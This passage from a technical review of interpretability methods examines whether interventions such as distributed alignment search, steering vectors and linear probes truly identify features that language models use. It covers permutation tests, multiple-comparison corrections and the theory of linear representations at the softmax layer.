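DAS searches for a direction that changes the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that DAS can find such a direction even when the model doesn't use the feature. The argument applies to the network from the start of this section, which stores the sentiment in the first number of its activation, although its output depends only on the second. A negative review has the activation (−1, 0) and a positive one has (1, 0).

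Neither number's own direction is any use for changing the output. Swapping the first number has no effect because the next layer doesn't read it, so Makelov and colleagues call such a direction disconnected. Swapping the second has no effect because it is 0 in both reviews, which makes its direction dormant. But consider the direction halfway between them, v = (1, 1)/√2. The two reviews differ by √2 along v, so swapping this component from the positive review into the negative one gives

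(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The output changes from 0 to 1. The disconnected part made the two reviews differ along v, and the dormant part turned that difference into a change in the output. Copying the entire activation would have given (1, 0) and an output of 0.

Makelov and colleagues report real cases of this problem in factual recall and in a name task, where a model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". In one MLP layer, swapping a learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping the whole layer's activation increased it by 8%. They found that the method can still work in the residual stream, where they identified a direction for the same information and confirmed it with further experiments on the model's workings. They consider the residual stream less prone to the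 problem.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including all the developers of DAS, argued that explanations most people would accept can also meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. They also argued that the cases Makelov and colleagues found in practice result from how that team trained and tested the directions.

The first objection is a strong one. Almost every direction in an MLP's neuron vector has some disconnected part, so that part alone can't be the sign of an illusion. A researcher also needs to know whether the rest of the direction varies with the feature in ordinary runs, and can check by removing the disconnected part of v and swapping along what remains. In the two-number network, that leaves (0, 1). Both reviews have the same value along (0, 1), so the effect disappears. If they also differed along this part, the swap would still change the output.

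The later paper *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) suggests a simpler check, which is to compare every learned swap with copying the whole activation at the same place. Copying involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts and the output responds roughly linearly, the effects of swapping the parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole. In the example, swapping along (1, 1) changes the output by +1 and swapping along (1, −1) changes it by −1, for a total of 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts change the output in the opposite direction.

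They also calculate how large the effect of a single direction can be. If Δ is the difference between the two activations and w is the direction in which the output rises fastest, with a length equal to its slope, the largest possible effect for one pair is

½(w·Δ + |w| × |Δ|).

The whole swap has an effect of w·Δ. In the example, Δ is (2, 0) and w is (0, 1), so the whole swap has no effect, while the best direction has an effect of 1. The best direction has 1.5 times the effect of the whole swap when the angle between w and Δ is 60°, and about three times when it is 79°.

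Intervening on a learned direction often changes a model's output more than replacing the input does. Tanyel and Ayvaz copied activations from one film review to another and measured how far this shifted the odds between "terrible" and "great". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, copying the whole of the last activation before the output must have exactly the same effect as replacing the review. Copying only the component along a direction learned by DAS had three times that effect. Across six small models, the multiple ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the review instead of making the new answer as likely as possible. The excess therefore came largely from the training objective, and a larger effect is not evidence that DAS has isolated the feature more cleanly.

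This comparison supports Makelov and colleagues' warning, though it doesn't decide every case. If copying the whole activation has no effect, the simplest explanation is that the model doesn't use the feature there. But two pathways might use it with effects that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because nearly every MLP layer between two components that exchange the information would need such a pair. The model might also store a copy elsewhere, or have backup components that take over after the swap. A researcher who swaps only one copy would then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the feature.

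### Did the intervention change only the feature?

Even when an intervention does change the output, the cause may be a property it wasn't meant to alter. For example, a vector meant to change a review's sentiment might also change its topic. Canby and colleagues therefore measure an intervention in two ways, with probes they did not use to design it.

Completeness is how fully the intervention gives the target feature its new value. If the intended value is "plural" and the separate probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after the intervention, completeness is 0.9. Selectivity is how little a probe for another feature changes. If that probe goes from 80% singular to 60%, it moves 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either one is low. For example, an intervention that does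 nothing has perfect selectivity but very low reliability.

The experiment tested six methods on BERT's choice of verbs in sentences from Wikipedia. The target was the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject, and the other feature was the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb. The training data for the separate probes made the two features independent, so that a probe for one would not rely on the other. The table shows the results in the last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

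| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets a new value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets a new value, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Sets a new value, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Sets a new value, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the feature, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
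| RLACE | Removes the feature, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Without the edit, BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time. At most edit strengths, AlterRep reduced this to nearly zero, so BERT almost always chose the verb for the opposite number. This is good evidence that BERT's output depends on the edited activation as predicted. However, a selectivity of 0.72 means the edit also disturbed the other noun's number, which could account for some of the effect.

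The removal methods may be better than they appear. A subject can be changed from "boy" to "boys", but no English sentence has a subject without number. The separate probes were therefore never trained on activations with number removed, so their outputs may mean little. Completeness has a similar limitation for every method, because it measures what a probe detects after the edit, and the later layers may use something else.

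The ranking also changed with depth. The non-linear methods were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent the subject's number more linearly in its later layers, but say that this neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis. In many steering studies, by contrast, linear steering worked best in the middle layers. The results are not directly comparable, because BERT is a small model with a different task, and Canby and colleagues compared methods within a layer, while the steering studies compared layers.

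*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same measures to Pythia-70M and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its own method, HDMI, had perfect completeness and higher reliability than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD, except in one set of grammar tests.

### If the map can be anything, so can the algorithm

DAS looks for variables only in linear subspaces. If a model might store a feature non-linearly, as the small recurrent networks with onion representations do, it seems natural to replace the matrix R with a more flexible invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this function can be arbitrarily complex, the test becomes empty. They show that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network under five assumptions:

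- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because such a map can act as a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can use it to calculate the value of any variable in any algorithm. After a swap, the map can return an activation that leads to whichever output the algorithm requires. All the algorithm's predictions are then correct, whatever the network normally does.

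Most of the assumptions are realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost certainly satisfies the second. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

A proof that a perfect map exists doesn't mean that training will find it, so the paper also reports experiments. In the first, a small network received four vectors and had to decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. The experiment tested whether the network computes the two equalities separately before comparing them. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network holds the two results. With non-linear maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy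 even on a network with random weights.

The second experiment used the name task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but with a non-linear map, the proposed algorithm matched models of every size perfectly even before training. These networks don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover. In the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training, while the linear map improved roughly in step with the model's performance.

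An almost perfect match to a network that can't do the task shows nothing about how the network works. A match is informative only if the permitted maps could have failed to produce it, so the maps need to be restricted. The linear maps did fail on the untrained models. The same problem came up in older debates about powerful probes, and intervening doesn't avoid it.

Instead of requiring a map to be linear, a researcher could limit the size of a non-linear map or require it to work on new kinds of input. A non-linear map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names failed on another. Linearity is also not always strict enough. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had partly learned the task themselves. Running the same search on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of a score comes from the search.

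According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear representation of a variable. This is some reason to start with linear maps, but only weak evidence that language models have no non-linear representations, because studies that allow only linear maps can't find them and studies that allow any map would find them everywhere.

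### What a claim about use has to fix

These experiments show that the use clause of Definition 4 needs more than a baseline and a second tolerance. The complete version below, written for sentiment, uses invented numbers and assumes that the researcher has already fixed the model, the representation location and the evaluation distribution.

| Item | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
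| Intervention | Swap the component along v between a positive and a negative review, with v fitted on other reviews | A flexible enough map matches any algorithm |
| Size | The source review's own value, with no multiplier | Someone can increase the strength until the output changes |
| Expected change | The odds of "dreadful" against "wonderful" shift by 50% to 110% of the effect of copying the whole activation | A dormant pathway counts as success |
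| Off-target limits | Separate probes for the film's genre and the review's length change their answers on at most 5% of reviews | Another feature causes the effect |
| Threshold | The expected change occurs in at least 80% of pairs | A good average hides reversals |

With 400 independent pairs, the 95% interval extends about four percentage points either side of the observed rate. The claim therefore fails if the expected change occurs in 75% of pairs, and passes if it occurs in 85% and the off-target limits also hold.

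For sentiment, the expected change is partly a matter of judgment. Board games are better in this respect because their rules determine the expected change. If an intervention changes one of the player's discs to the opponent's in Othello-GPT's representation of the board, a researcher can work out which moves would be legal on the new board and compare them with the network's predictions. The limits on off-target effects apply to the other 63 tiles.

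A failed test refutes the claim about this v, but another direction at the same location might pass. For probes, a researcher can rule out every alternative by showing that even the lowest training loss is too high. This is harder for DAS, because the swapped activation passes through the rest of the network and training can get stuck on a poor direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz's theory lets a researcher calculate, without training anything, approximately the largest average effect that any single direction can have. If that is clearly below the expected change, no single direction at that location will pass the test. This happened in one version of the name task with twenty names. In every model they tested, even the best direction they found had less effect than replacing the whole input.

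## Statistical tests against chance

Any score for a probe or an intervention may be partly luck. Researchers can use a statistical test to calculate how often luck alone would produce a score at least as high. Lee and colleagues list only two papers that test the linear representation hypothesis this way, and a 2026 workshop paper adds a third.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no relation between two things, such as a film review's sentiment and its position along some direction. The researcher then chooses a test statistic, a number calculated from the data, such as accuracy. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%.

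A permutation test finds this probability by shuffling the labels. Suppose there are four positive and four negative reviews, and every positive one lies further along the direction than every negative one. If sentiment and position were unrelated, all 70 ways of labeling four of the eight reviews positive would be equally likely. Only one of them separates the reviews this well, so the p-value is 1/70, or 1.4%. With more data, researchers sample shuffles at random. If b out of N shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1), so 100 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/101.

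This example assumes the researcher chose the direction beforehand. If she trained a probe to find it, she has to train a new probe on every shuffle and score it on held-out reviews, because a probe can fit shuffled training labels perfectly in thousands of dimensions.

Lee and colleagues distinguish scientific hypotheses from statistical ones, following the neuroscientist Bradley Alger. A scientific hypothesis is an explanatory claim about the world, such as "this model represents sentiment linearly at layer 16". A statistical hypothesis is a formal statement within a test, such as "the probe's accuracy is 50%". Rejecting the statistical hypothesis may support the scientific one, but many other explanations would lead to the same rejection.

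### Embeddings with shuffled attributes

In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested for additive representation in embeddings, vectors that each stand for a whole sentence, word or person. Their main data were 2,458 sentences, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a named cinema in Newark has the concepts genre, theatre name and location.

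The sentences contained 90 combinations of concepts, and Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each combination. They left out one combination at a time, estimated a vector for each concept from the rest, and predicted the missing combination's embedding by adding up the vectors for its concepts. They measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings, and how often the actual embedding was among the five nearest to the prediction. To get a baseline, they shuffled the pairing of concepts and sentences 100 times.

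| Model | Cosine, real | Cosine, shuffled | In nearest five, real | In nearest five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

All these differences were significant at p < 0.01, the lowest level that 100 shuffles can reach. Llama has the highest cosine mainly because its embeddings all point in similar directions, which also raises the shuffled cosine.

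Ignoring the baseline can reverse a conclusion about layers. In SBERT, the cosine falls from 0.94 in the second-to-last layer to 0.78 in the last, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the last layer is less additive. But the shuffled cosine falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the cosine exceeds its baseline by 0.29 in the last layer and by only 0.11 in the second-to-last.

They also tested BERT at different stages of training. Before training, the cosine was 0.988 for both real and shuffled pairings, which they took to mean that the untrained embeddings do not capture relations between concepts. But even then, the actual embedding was among the nearest five 44% of the time, as often as after a million training steps, whereas guessing among 90 combinations would give about 6%. This is probably because sentences with the same concepts share words, and a network with random weights preserves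 some of that similarity. A permutation test can therefore detect a real relation in an untrained network.

A second statistic used canonical correlation analysis, which weights the concepts and the embedding's entries so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. The real pairings again gave higher correlations than the shuffled ones for SBERT and OpenAI's model. Guo and colleagues skipped Llama because its embeddings are large. With 4,096 entries per embedding and only 2,458 sentences, the method would normally find a perfect correlation for both real and shuffled pairings, so the test could not have distinguished them.

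The results for other data varied widely. For users of a film-rating site, the method identified the right one of 14 combinations of gender and age 94% of the time. For 278 words, such as "weightily", split into roots and suffixes, the squared error was only 9% below the lowest error in any shuffle. Both results were significant, although the sums leave out much of what the word vectors contain.

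### Image attributes above 50%

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that a classifier trained to the optimum represents the hidden properties of its inputs linearly if the process that generates the data meets certain conditions. One condition is that the properties of each class scatter around a centre on a sphere.

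They looked for supporting evidence in ImageNet-X, a set of photographs in which people have marked attributes such as whether an image is darker than usual. They trained linear probes for these attributes on the second-to-last layer of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and ViT-b-16. For each attribute, they drew ten random subsamples in which half the images had the attribute, and averaged the probes' accuracy. They tested the null hypothesis of 50% accuracy with a t-test, which divides the excess over 50% by its standard error, and lowered the significance level to 0.05/85 because they made 85 comparisons.

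Most attributes passed, but probes could also decode "darker" and "brighter" from the raw images or from untrained networks. In one set of simpler, computer-generated images, a linear function of the raw pixels already predicted an object's horizontal position with a correlation of 0.92, and training raised this only to between 0.97 and 0.99. In another set, training raised the correlation for an object's angle from 0.04 to as much as 0.93. Both correlations are far above chance in the trained networks, but training made a large difference only for angle.

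The t-test also treats the ten subsamples as independent, although they come from the same photographs. Drawing more subsamples would shrink the standard error without adding any images. A probe can also pass with low accuracy. If it averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point across the ten subsamples, it would pass even at a significance level of 0.05/85.

### What rejecting "no relation" leaves open

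A mostly non-linear relation can still have a linear part large enough for a test to reject the null hypothesis of no relation. In Othello-GPT, no linear function recovers the colours of discs over all positions, but a linear probe can identify the empty tiles, so a permutation test with enough games would easily reject the null hypothesis.

Lee and colleagues give a more extreme example, a test that can only reject the hypothesis that embeddings follow a multivariate normal distribution. Many distributions are not normal, and most of them have nothing to do with features as directions. Lee and colleagues also object that statistical tests rely on assumptions about how the data arise. This objection applies to the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues, but much less to a permutation test, which assumes only that every pairing is equally likely under the null hypothesis. That assumption can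 fail when many inputs are near-copies of one another, and the researcher then has to shuffle whole groups of near-copies.

With enough data, even a tiny effect becomes statistically significant. A probe that classifies 51% of 100,000 balanced reviews correctly is more than six standard errors above chance. A better null hypothesis for the formation clause of Definition 4 is that the error exceeds the tolerance. The researcher can reject that hypothesis only if the probe is good enough.

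Testing whether training produced the structure requires another null hypothesis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing the trained network with copies that have random weights, analysed by the same method. For probing, this eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the effect sizes in standard analyses. A linear probe can score well even on a random network because, as Kutluozen and colleagues prove, the number of random features it needs grows only in proportion to the number of hidden variables, for variables of a given smoothness. A higher score on the trained network is evidence that training produced the structure, but the structure may still be only partly linear.

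### Do steering vectors contain the right features?

The third test concerns steering vectors. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Shukla turns the linear representation hypothesis into a prediction about sparse autoencoders. If a steering vector encodes a concept, the autoencoder's decomposition of that vector should include the dictionary feature for that concept more often than expected by chance.

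Shukla used 950 concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering and concept detection, and CryptoBench, a security benchmark. He tested vectors from four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small chat model from Google, for a total of 20 configurations. A vector recovered its concept if the matching feature was among the top 20 in its decomposition. In any configuration, at most 0.4% of vectors did, or about four in 950. After a correction for the 20 configurations, no configuration's recovery rate was significantly above chance in a binomial test, which calculates how likely a given number of recoveries would be by luck.

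Some analytical methods, which don't train a vector by gradient descent, seemed to produce vectors that aligned with the autoencoder's features, but those features were mostly for formatting and syntax. The gradient-trained vectors changed the model's behaviour most, yet were almost at right angles to the features for their concepts. Shukla therefore proposes Structural Specificity Testing, a protocol that checks whether a vector recovers concept-specific features more often than calibrated null baselines do.

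The test was very easy to pass. Suppose the dictionary has 16,384 features, with one matching feature per concept. A random choice of 20 features would then recover about 1.2 of the 950 concepts. Six recoveries in one configuration would have been significant even after the correction, so a method could have passed while failing on more than 99% of concepts.

The correction also makes a negative conclusion easier to reach. In the same example, four recoveries would have a p-value of about 3%, which is significant only without the correction. The recovery rate is therefore better evidence than the p-value. If four of 950 vectors recover their concepts, the 95% interval for the recovery rate extends only to about 1.1%, so nearly all the vectors fail regardless of the correction.

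### Which assumption failed?

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis may still be true and one of those assumptions false. Shukla's prediction depends on at least three assumptions besides linear representation.

One assumption is that the autoencoder has a correctly labelled feature for each concept. *AxBench*, the source of some of the concepts, gives reason to doubt this. On two models from the same family as the one tested, including one of the same size, sparse autoencoders were not competitive at detecting concepts, and simple methods such as taking the difference between mean activations did best. That difference is a direction, so a concept can have a usable direction even when the labelled feature matches it poorly. Another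 autoencoder trained on the same activations may also have different features.

The prediction also assumes that a sparse autoencoder can decompose a steering vector. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) investigates why such decompositions can mislead. An autoencoder writes an activation as a sum of features with no negative weights, while a steering vector is often the difference between two average activations. A vector for "cheerful minus gloomy", for example, may need a negative weight on "gloomy". In earlier work on GPT-2 XL, removing seemingly irrelevant features from a steering vector sometimes made it work better.

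Finally, the steering vector has to be the concept's own direction. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that many different vectors at the same layer can have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. In its experiments, vectors altered by an orthogonal perturbation kept 95% to 100% of their effect. A successful vector can therefore differ greatly from the direction the model normally uses. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly always almost at right angles to each other, so it is unremarkable for a vector to be nearly at right angles to a feature.

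Shukla's result therefore supports his title, because a vector's effect on behaviour is poor evidence that it matches a labelled feature. But the result doesn't refute the claim that Gemma represents these 950 concepts linearly. To test that claim more directly, a researcher could first check on new text that each feature detects its concept, and keep only the concepts that pass. The researcher could also build artificial steering vectors from known features and confirm that the decomposition recovers those features. If both checks succeeded and real steering vectors still didn't match their labelled features, the problem would be in the vectors.

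Incomplete concept labels can cause the same problem in additive tests. Guo and colleagues note that a theatre's name may reveal its location even when the sentence's labels omit location. Their sums could then miss the actual embedding even if the representation is additive.

### Searching through layers

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon's brain and found what looked like activity. They had deliberately tested thousands of points without correcting for the number of tests, to show that this can produce false positives. Researchers who try a probe at every layer and report the best one run the same risk, though with fewer tests.

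Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which contains any information about the feature. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81.

With 500 balanced test reviews, the best of 32 useless, independent probes would average about 54.6% accuracy. Real layers are not independent, because each adds to the residual stream it receives, so tests at neighbouring layers tend to pass or fail together. If all 32 tests always agreed, the chance of a false positive would be only 5%. For a real model, the chance will usually lie between 5% and the figure for independent tests.

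The simplest remedy is to name one layer in advance or choose it on a separate sample. A researcher who wants to test all 32 layers on the same sample can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each layer then needs a p-value of at most 0.05/32, or about 0.16%. This limits the chance of one or more false positives to 5% however the layers are correlated, but it can miss weak effects. A permutation test also needs at least 639 shuffles to produce a p-value that low. Guo and colleagues tested seven layers of SBERT with 100 shuffles each, which is too few for any layer to pass a Bonferroni correction, although the gap between 59% and 4% in the last layer leaves little doubt about that layer's result.

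A permutation test can also account for the correlation between layers. The researcher applies the same shuffled labels to every layer, trains all 32 probes and records only the best accuracy. After many shuffles, she compares the best accuracy with the real labels to the recorded values. If she also searched over token positions or penalties on the probe's weights, she has to repeat that search in every shuffle.

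## Theory of single concepts, the final layer and the choice of coordinates

A permutation test can show that a linear relation is unlikely to be due to chance, but not why a network would have one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) gives the best-known theory, which addresses this question for one concept at a time. It analyses the last step of a language model's computation, where the model turns its final activation into probabilities for the next word.

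### Pairs of words that differ in one concept

At the final layer, the model has a vector λ, the activation for the text so far, and a fixed vector γ for each word in its vocabulary. The probability that a word comes next is proportional to exp(λ·γ), a rule known as the softmax.

Park and colleagues define a concept as a property of the next word that can change while everything else stays the same. They specify each concept by counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", which differ only in gender. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The choice between English and French is not separable from the choice between English and Russian, because a word can't be both French and Russian.

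Park and colleagues distinguish three things that "linear representation" can mean:

- Subspace: the vector from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the vectors for all other pairs of the concept.
- Measurement: a linear probe on the activation gives the probability of the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves separable concepts alone.

The first leads to the second in two lines. Suppose the next word is either "king" or "queen". When we divide one softmax probability by the other, the normalising constant cancels, which leaves

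log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·γ(queen) − λ·γ(king) = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If the subspace notion holds, the difference in the last bracket is a positive multiple of a gender direction that all pairs share. The log-odds are then a linear function of the activation, with that direction as the weights.

Most of this is true by construction. The equation holds for any two words in any network that ends in a softmax, even one with random weights, so no experiment on a single pair could contradict it. The further claim that many pairs share a direction is falsifiable.

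A direction computed from word pairs can differ from the one a trained probe learns. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained to recognise French might also pick up gender, whereas the word-pair direction would not.

### The causal inner product

The third notion needs a different vector. We can treat the toy network's vectors for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" as word vectors, with the gender direction (−1, 2) and the royalty direction (3, 1). Adding (−1, 2) to λ raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 5 but also lowers the log-odds of "king" against "man" by 1, since (−1, 2)·(3, 1) = −1. Adding (−1, 3) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 7 and leaves the log-odds of "king" against "man" unchanged.

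Park and colleagues prove that a concept's steering vector always has a positive product with the concept's own word direction and a zero product with the direction of every separable concept. In principle, a researcher could find the steering vector from pairs of contexts that change the odds of one concept and no other, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Such pairs are hard to find, so Park and colleagues calculate the steering vector from the word vectors instead.

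To do this, they change how angles are measured. An inner product assigns a number to two vectors, aᵀMb, and the vectors are perpendicular if that number is zero. If M is the identity matrix, this is ordinary geometry. A causal inner product is one whose M makes the directions of all separable concepts perpendicular. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, multiplying a concept's word direction by this M yields its steering vector. In the toy network, a suitable M has rows (5, −1) and (−1, 10). It turns (−1, 2) into (−7, 21), which is 7 times (−1, 3). The causal inner product unifies the three notions in the sense that one matrix converts the vector used to measure a concept into the vector used to change it.

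Finding M directly would require a list of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that separable concepts are uncorrelated among words drawn at random from the vocabulary. For example, whether a random word is French should be nearly unrelated to whether it refers to a man or a woman. They can then use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors as M. This works exactly in the toy network, because its four words contain each combination of gender and royalty once. If we delete "queen" and recalculate, gender and royalty have a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0.

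Even with the assumption, M is not unique. In a space of d dimensions, d numbers remain free. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and say they have no principle for choosing them.

### The tests on LLaMA-2

They tested the theory on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts with between 4 and 63 word pairs each. Twenty-two of the concepts, such as singular versus plural, came from BATS. The others were four language pairs and the contrast between common and rare words.

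For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the difference between the two left-out words pointed along it. For 26 concepts, these differences aligned with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". One likely reason is that a bus has many parts, so the difference between the words isn't a single two-valued property.

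The direction from French to Spanish words also separated passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones, while the gender direction didn't. The intervention used fifteen contexts where the expected next word was "king". After "Long live the", adding enough of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed.

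This intervention shows less than it would at an earlier layer. No computation follows the final activation except the softmax, so the change in log-odds can be calculated from the word vectors without running the model. The experiment confirms that the calculated vector does not affect other concepts, which is a fact about how the word vectors are arranged. It can't show that later layers use the direction, because there are no later layers.

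### Why training might align the pairs

The softmax doesn't require the vector from "king" to "queen" to be parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman". In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) ask why training would make them parallel. In their model of language, every next word determines the value of every binary concept, while a context determines only some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender.

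Jiang and colleagues give two arguments for why the differences between paired word vectors are parallel. The first assumes that whenever a context leaves gender open, the log-odds of feminine against masculine are the same for every word pair. The differences for any two pairs then have the same inner product with every such context vector, so they can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of those context vectors. The assumption holds if all concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict for real language. The odds of "actress" against "actor", for example, need not equal those of "queen" against "king".

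The second route uses contexts that settle the concept. After a context that settles the gender as feminine, the masculine word should have a probability of zero. A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps lengthening the vectors. Let w₁ be the vector of the feminine context, w₀ that of the masculine one, and Δ the difference between the feminine and masculine word in some pair. The relevant part of the loss is

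exp(−Δ·w₁) + exp(Δ·w₀).

This is a small classification task, in which Δ needs a positive inner product with w₁ and a negative one with w₀. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent on such a loss turns Δ towards the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on w₁ and w₀, which are the same for every word pair, so every Δ ends up pointing the same way, wherever it started. If training also adjusts the contexts, and all the vectors start out perpendicular to one another and equally long, the difference between the contexts aligns with the Δs too.

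The theorem covers only a simplified part of next-word prediction, in the limit of endless training. Jiang and colleagues therefore simulated the whole task with three to seven concepts and as many dimensions as concepts. The average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, they took sentences in two languages, averaged the difference between their activations, and compared this average with the 27 word-pair directions. Directions for matching languages aligned better than those for unrelated concepts, as predicted, but the cosines were lower than in the simulation. They attribute the lower cosines to the complexity of real language.

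A prediction of "better than unrelated concepts" is easy to meet. The theory would be easier to falsify if it also predicted how the cosines change during training. In the simulations they rose as the loss fell, and OLMo's intermediate weights could be used to check whether the same happens there. If the pairs in OLMo were fully aligned early on and then drifted apart as its predictions improved, gradient descent would be a poor explanation for the alignment.

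Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask an identifiability question: if a model predicts the next word perfectly, how much does that determine about its final activation? They assume that discrete concepts, related to one another in any way, produce both the context and the next word. They then set the softmax formula equal to the true probabilities and solve for the activation. The result is approximately

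λ = A·(log p(c₁), log p(c₂), …) + b,

where p(cᵢ) is the probability, given the text so far, of one complete combination of concept values. Ten binary concepts have 1,024 such combinations. A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The proof requires word vectors that vary in enough directions, and a context and next word that together nearly settle the concepts. Further conditions limit how much the inferred concepts can change from one word to another.

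According to this formula, the activation represents a logarithm of probability linearly. If two contexts differ in one binary concept, their activations should differ along a fixed vector, in proportion to the difference in log-odds. Going from 50% to 90% should then move the activation as far as going from 90% to 98.8%, because each step multiplies the odds by nine. A researcher could test this prediction with contexts of graded ambiguity.

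Liu and colleagues ran a weaker test. For each of the 27 concepts, they calculated a difference vector and trained a linear classifier on the same word pairs. They then scaled the difference vectors and the classifiers' weights to length 1 and took the dot product of every difference vector with every classifier's weights. In the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, the products were close to 1 for matching concepts and much lower otherwise. But random vectors could produce much the same results. With a few dozen examples in thousands of dimensions, a classifier's weights will lie close to the difference vector for the same word pairs, and vectors for unrelated concepts will be nearly perpendicular by chance.

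### Does the result extend to earlier layers?

All these proofs use the softmax formula, so they apply only to the activation that feeds into the softmax. Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers. At an earlier layer with activation h, the rest of the network computes λ = F(h), and the log-odds become F(h)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). This is linear in h only if F is linear, at least along the directions that matter.

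Suppose a network is trained to name the colour of an Othello disc, and an early layer represents two features along separate directions: whether the disc belongs to the player to move, and which player that is. By the theorem, the log-odds of "black" against "white" would have to be linear in the final layer. The theorem doesn't apply to the early layer, where no linear probe could recover the colour, because colour is the exclusive or of the two features.

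Lee and colleagues nevertheless suggest in an appendix that the three notions can be unified without restricting the analysis to the final layer. They define the feature's score as the product of the activation with the feature vector v. Adding αv to the activation h then changes the score to

(h + αv)·v = h·v + α|v|².

The intervention therefore raises the measurement by a predictable amount. The algebra is right, but it holds for every vector v in every network, including a v chosen at random, and it contains no term for the later layers. The network from the section on interventions stores a review's sentiment in a number that no later computation uses. Adding to that number raises the score by the amount the formula gives but leaves the output unchanged. The argument shows that the edit changes the researcher's measurement, but it is no evidence that the edit changes the model's behaviour.

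The argument is sounder if adding v to the activation for "king" gives exactly the activation for "queen", as in the toy network. In real models the match is approximate, and non-linear layers can magnify a small error, so researchers have to check the output.

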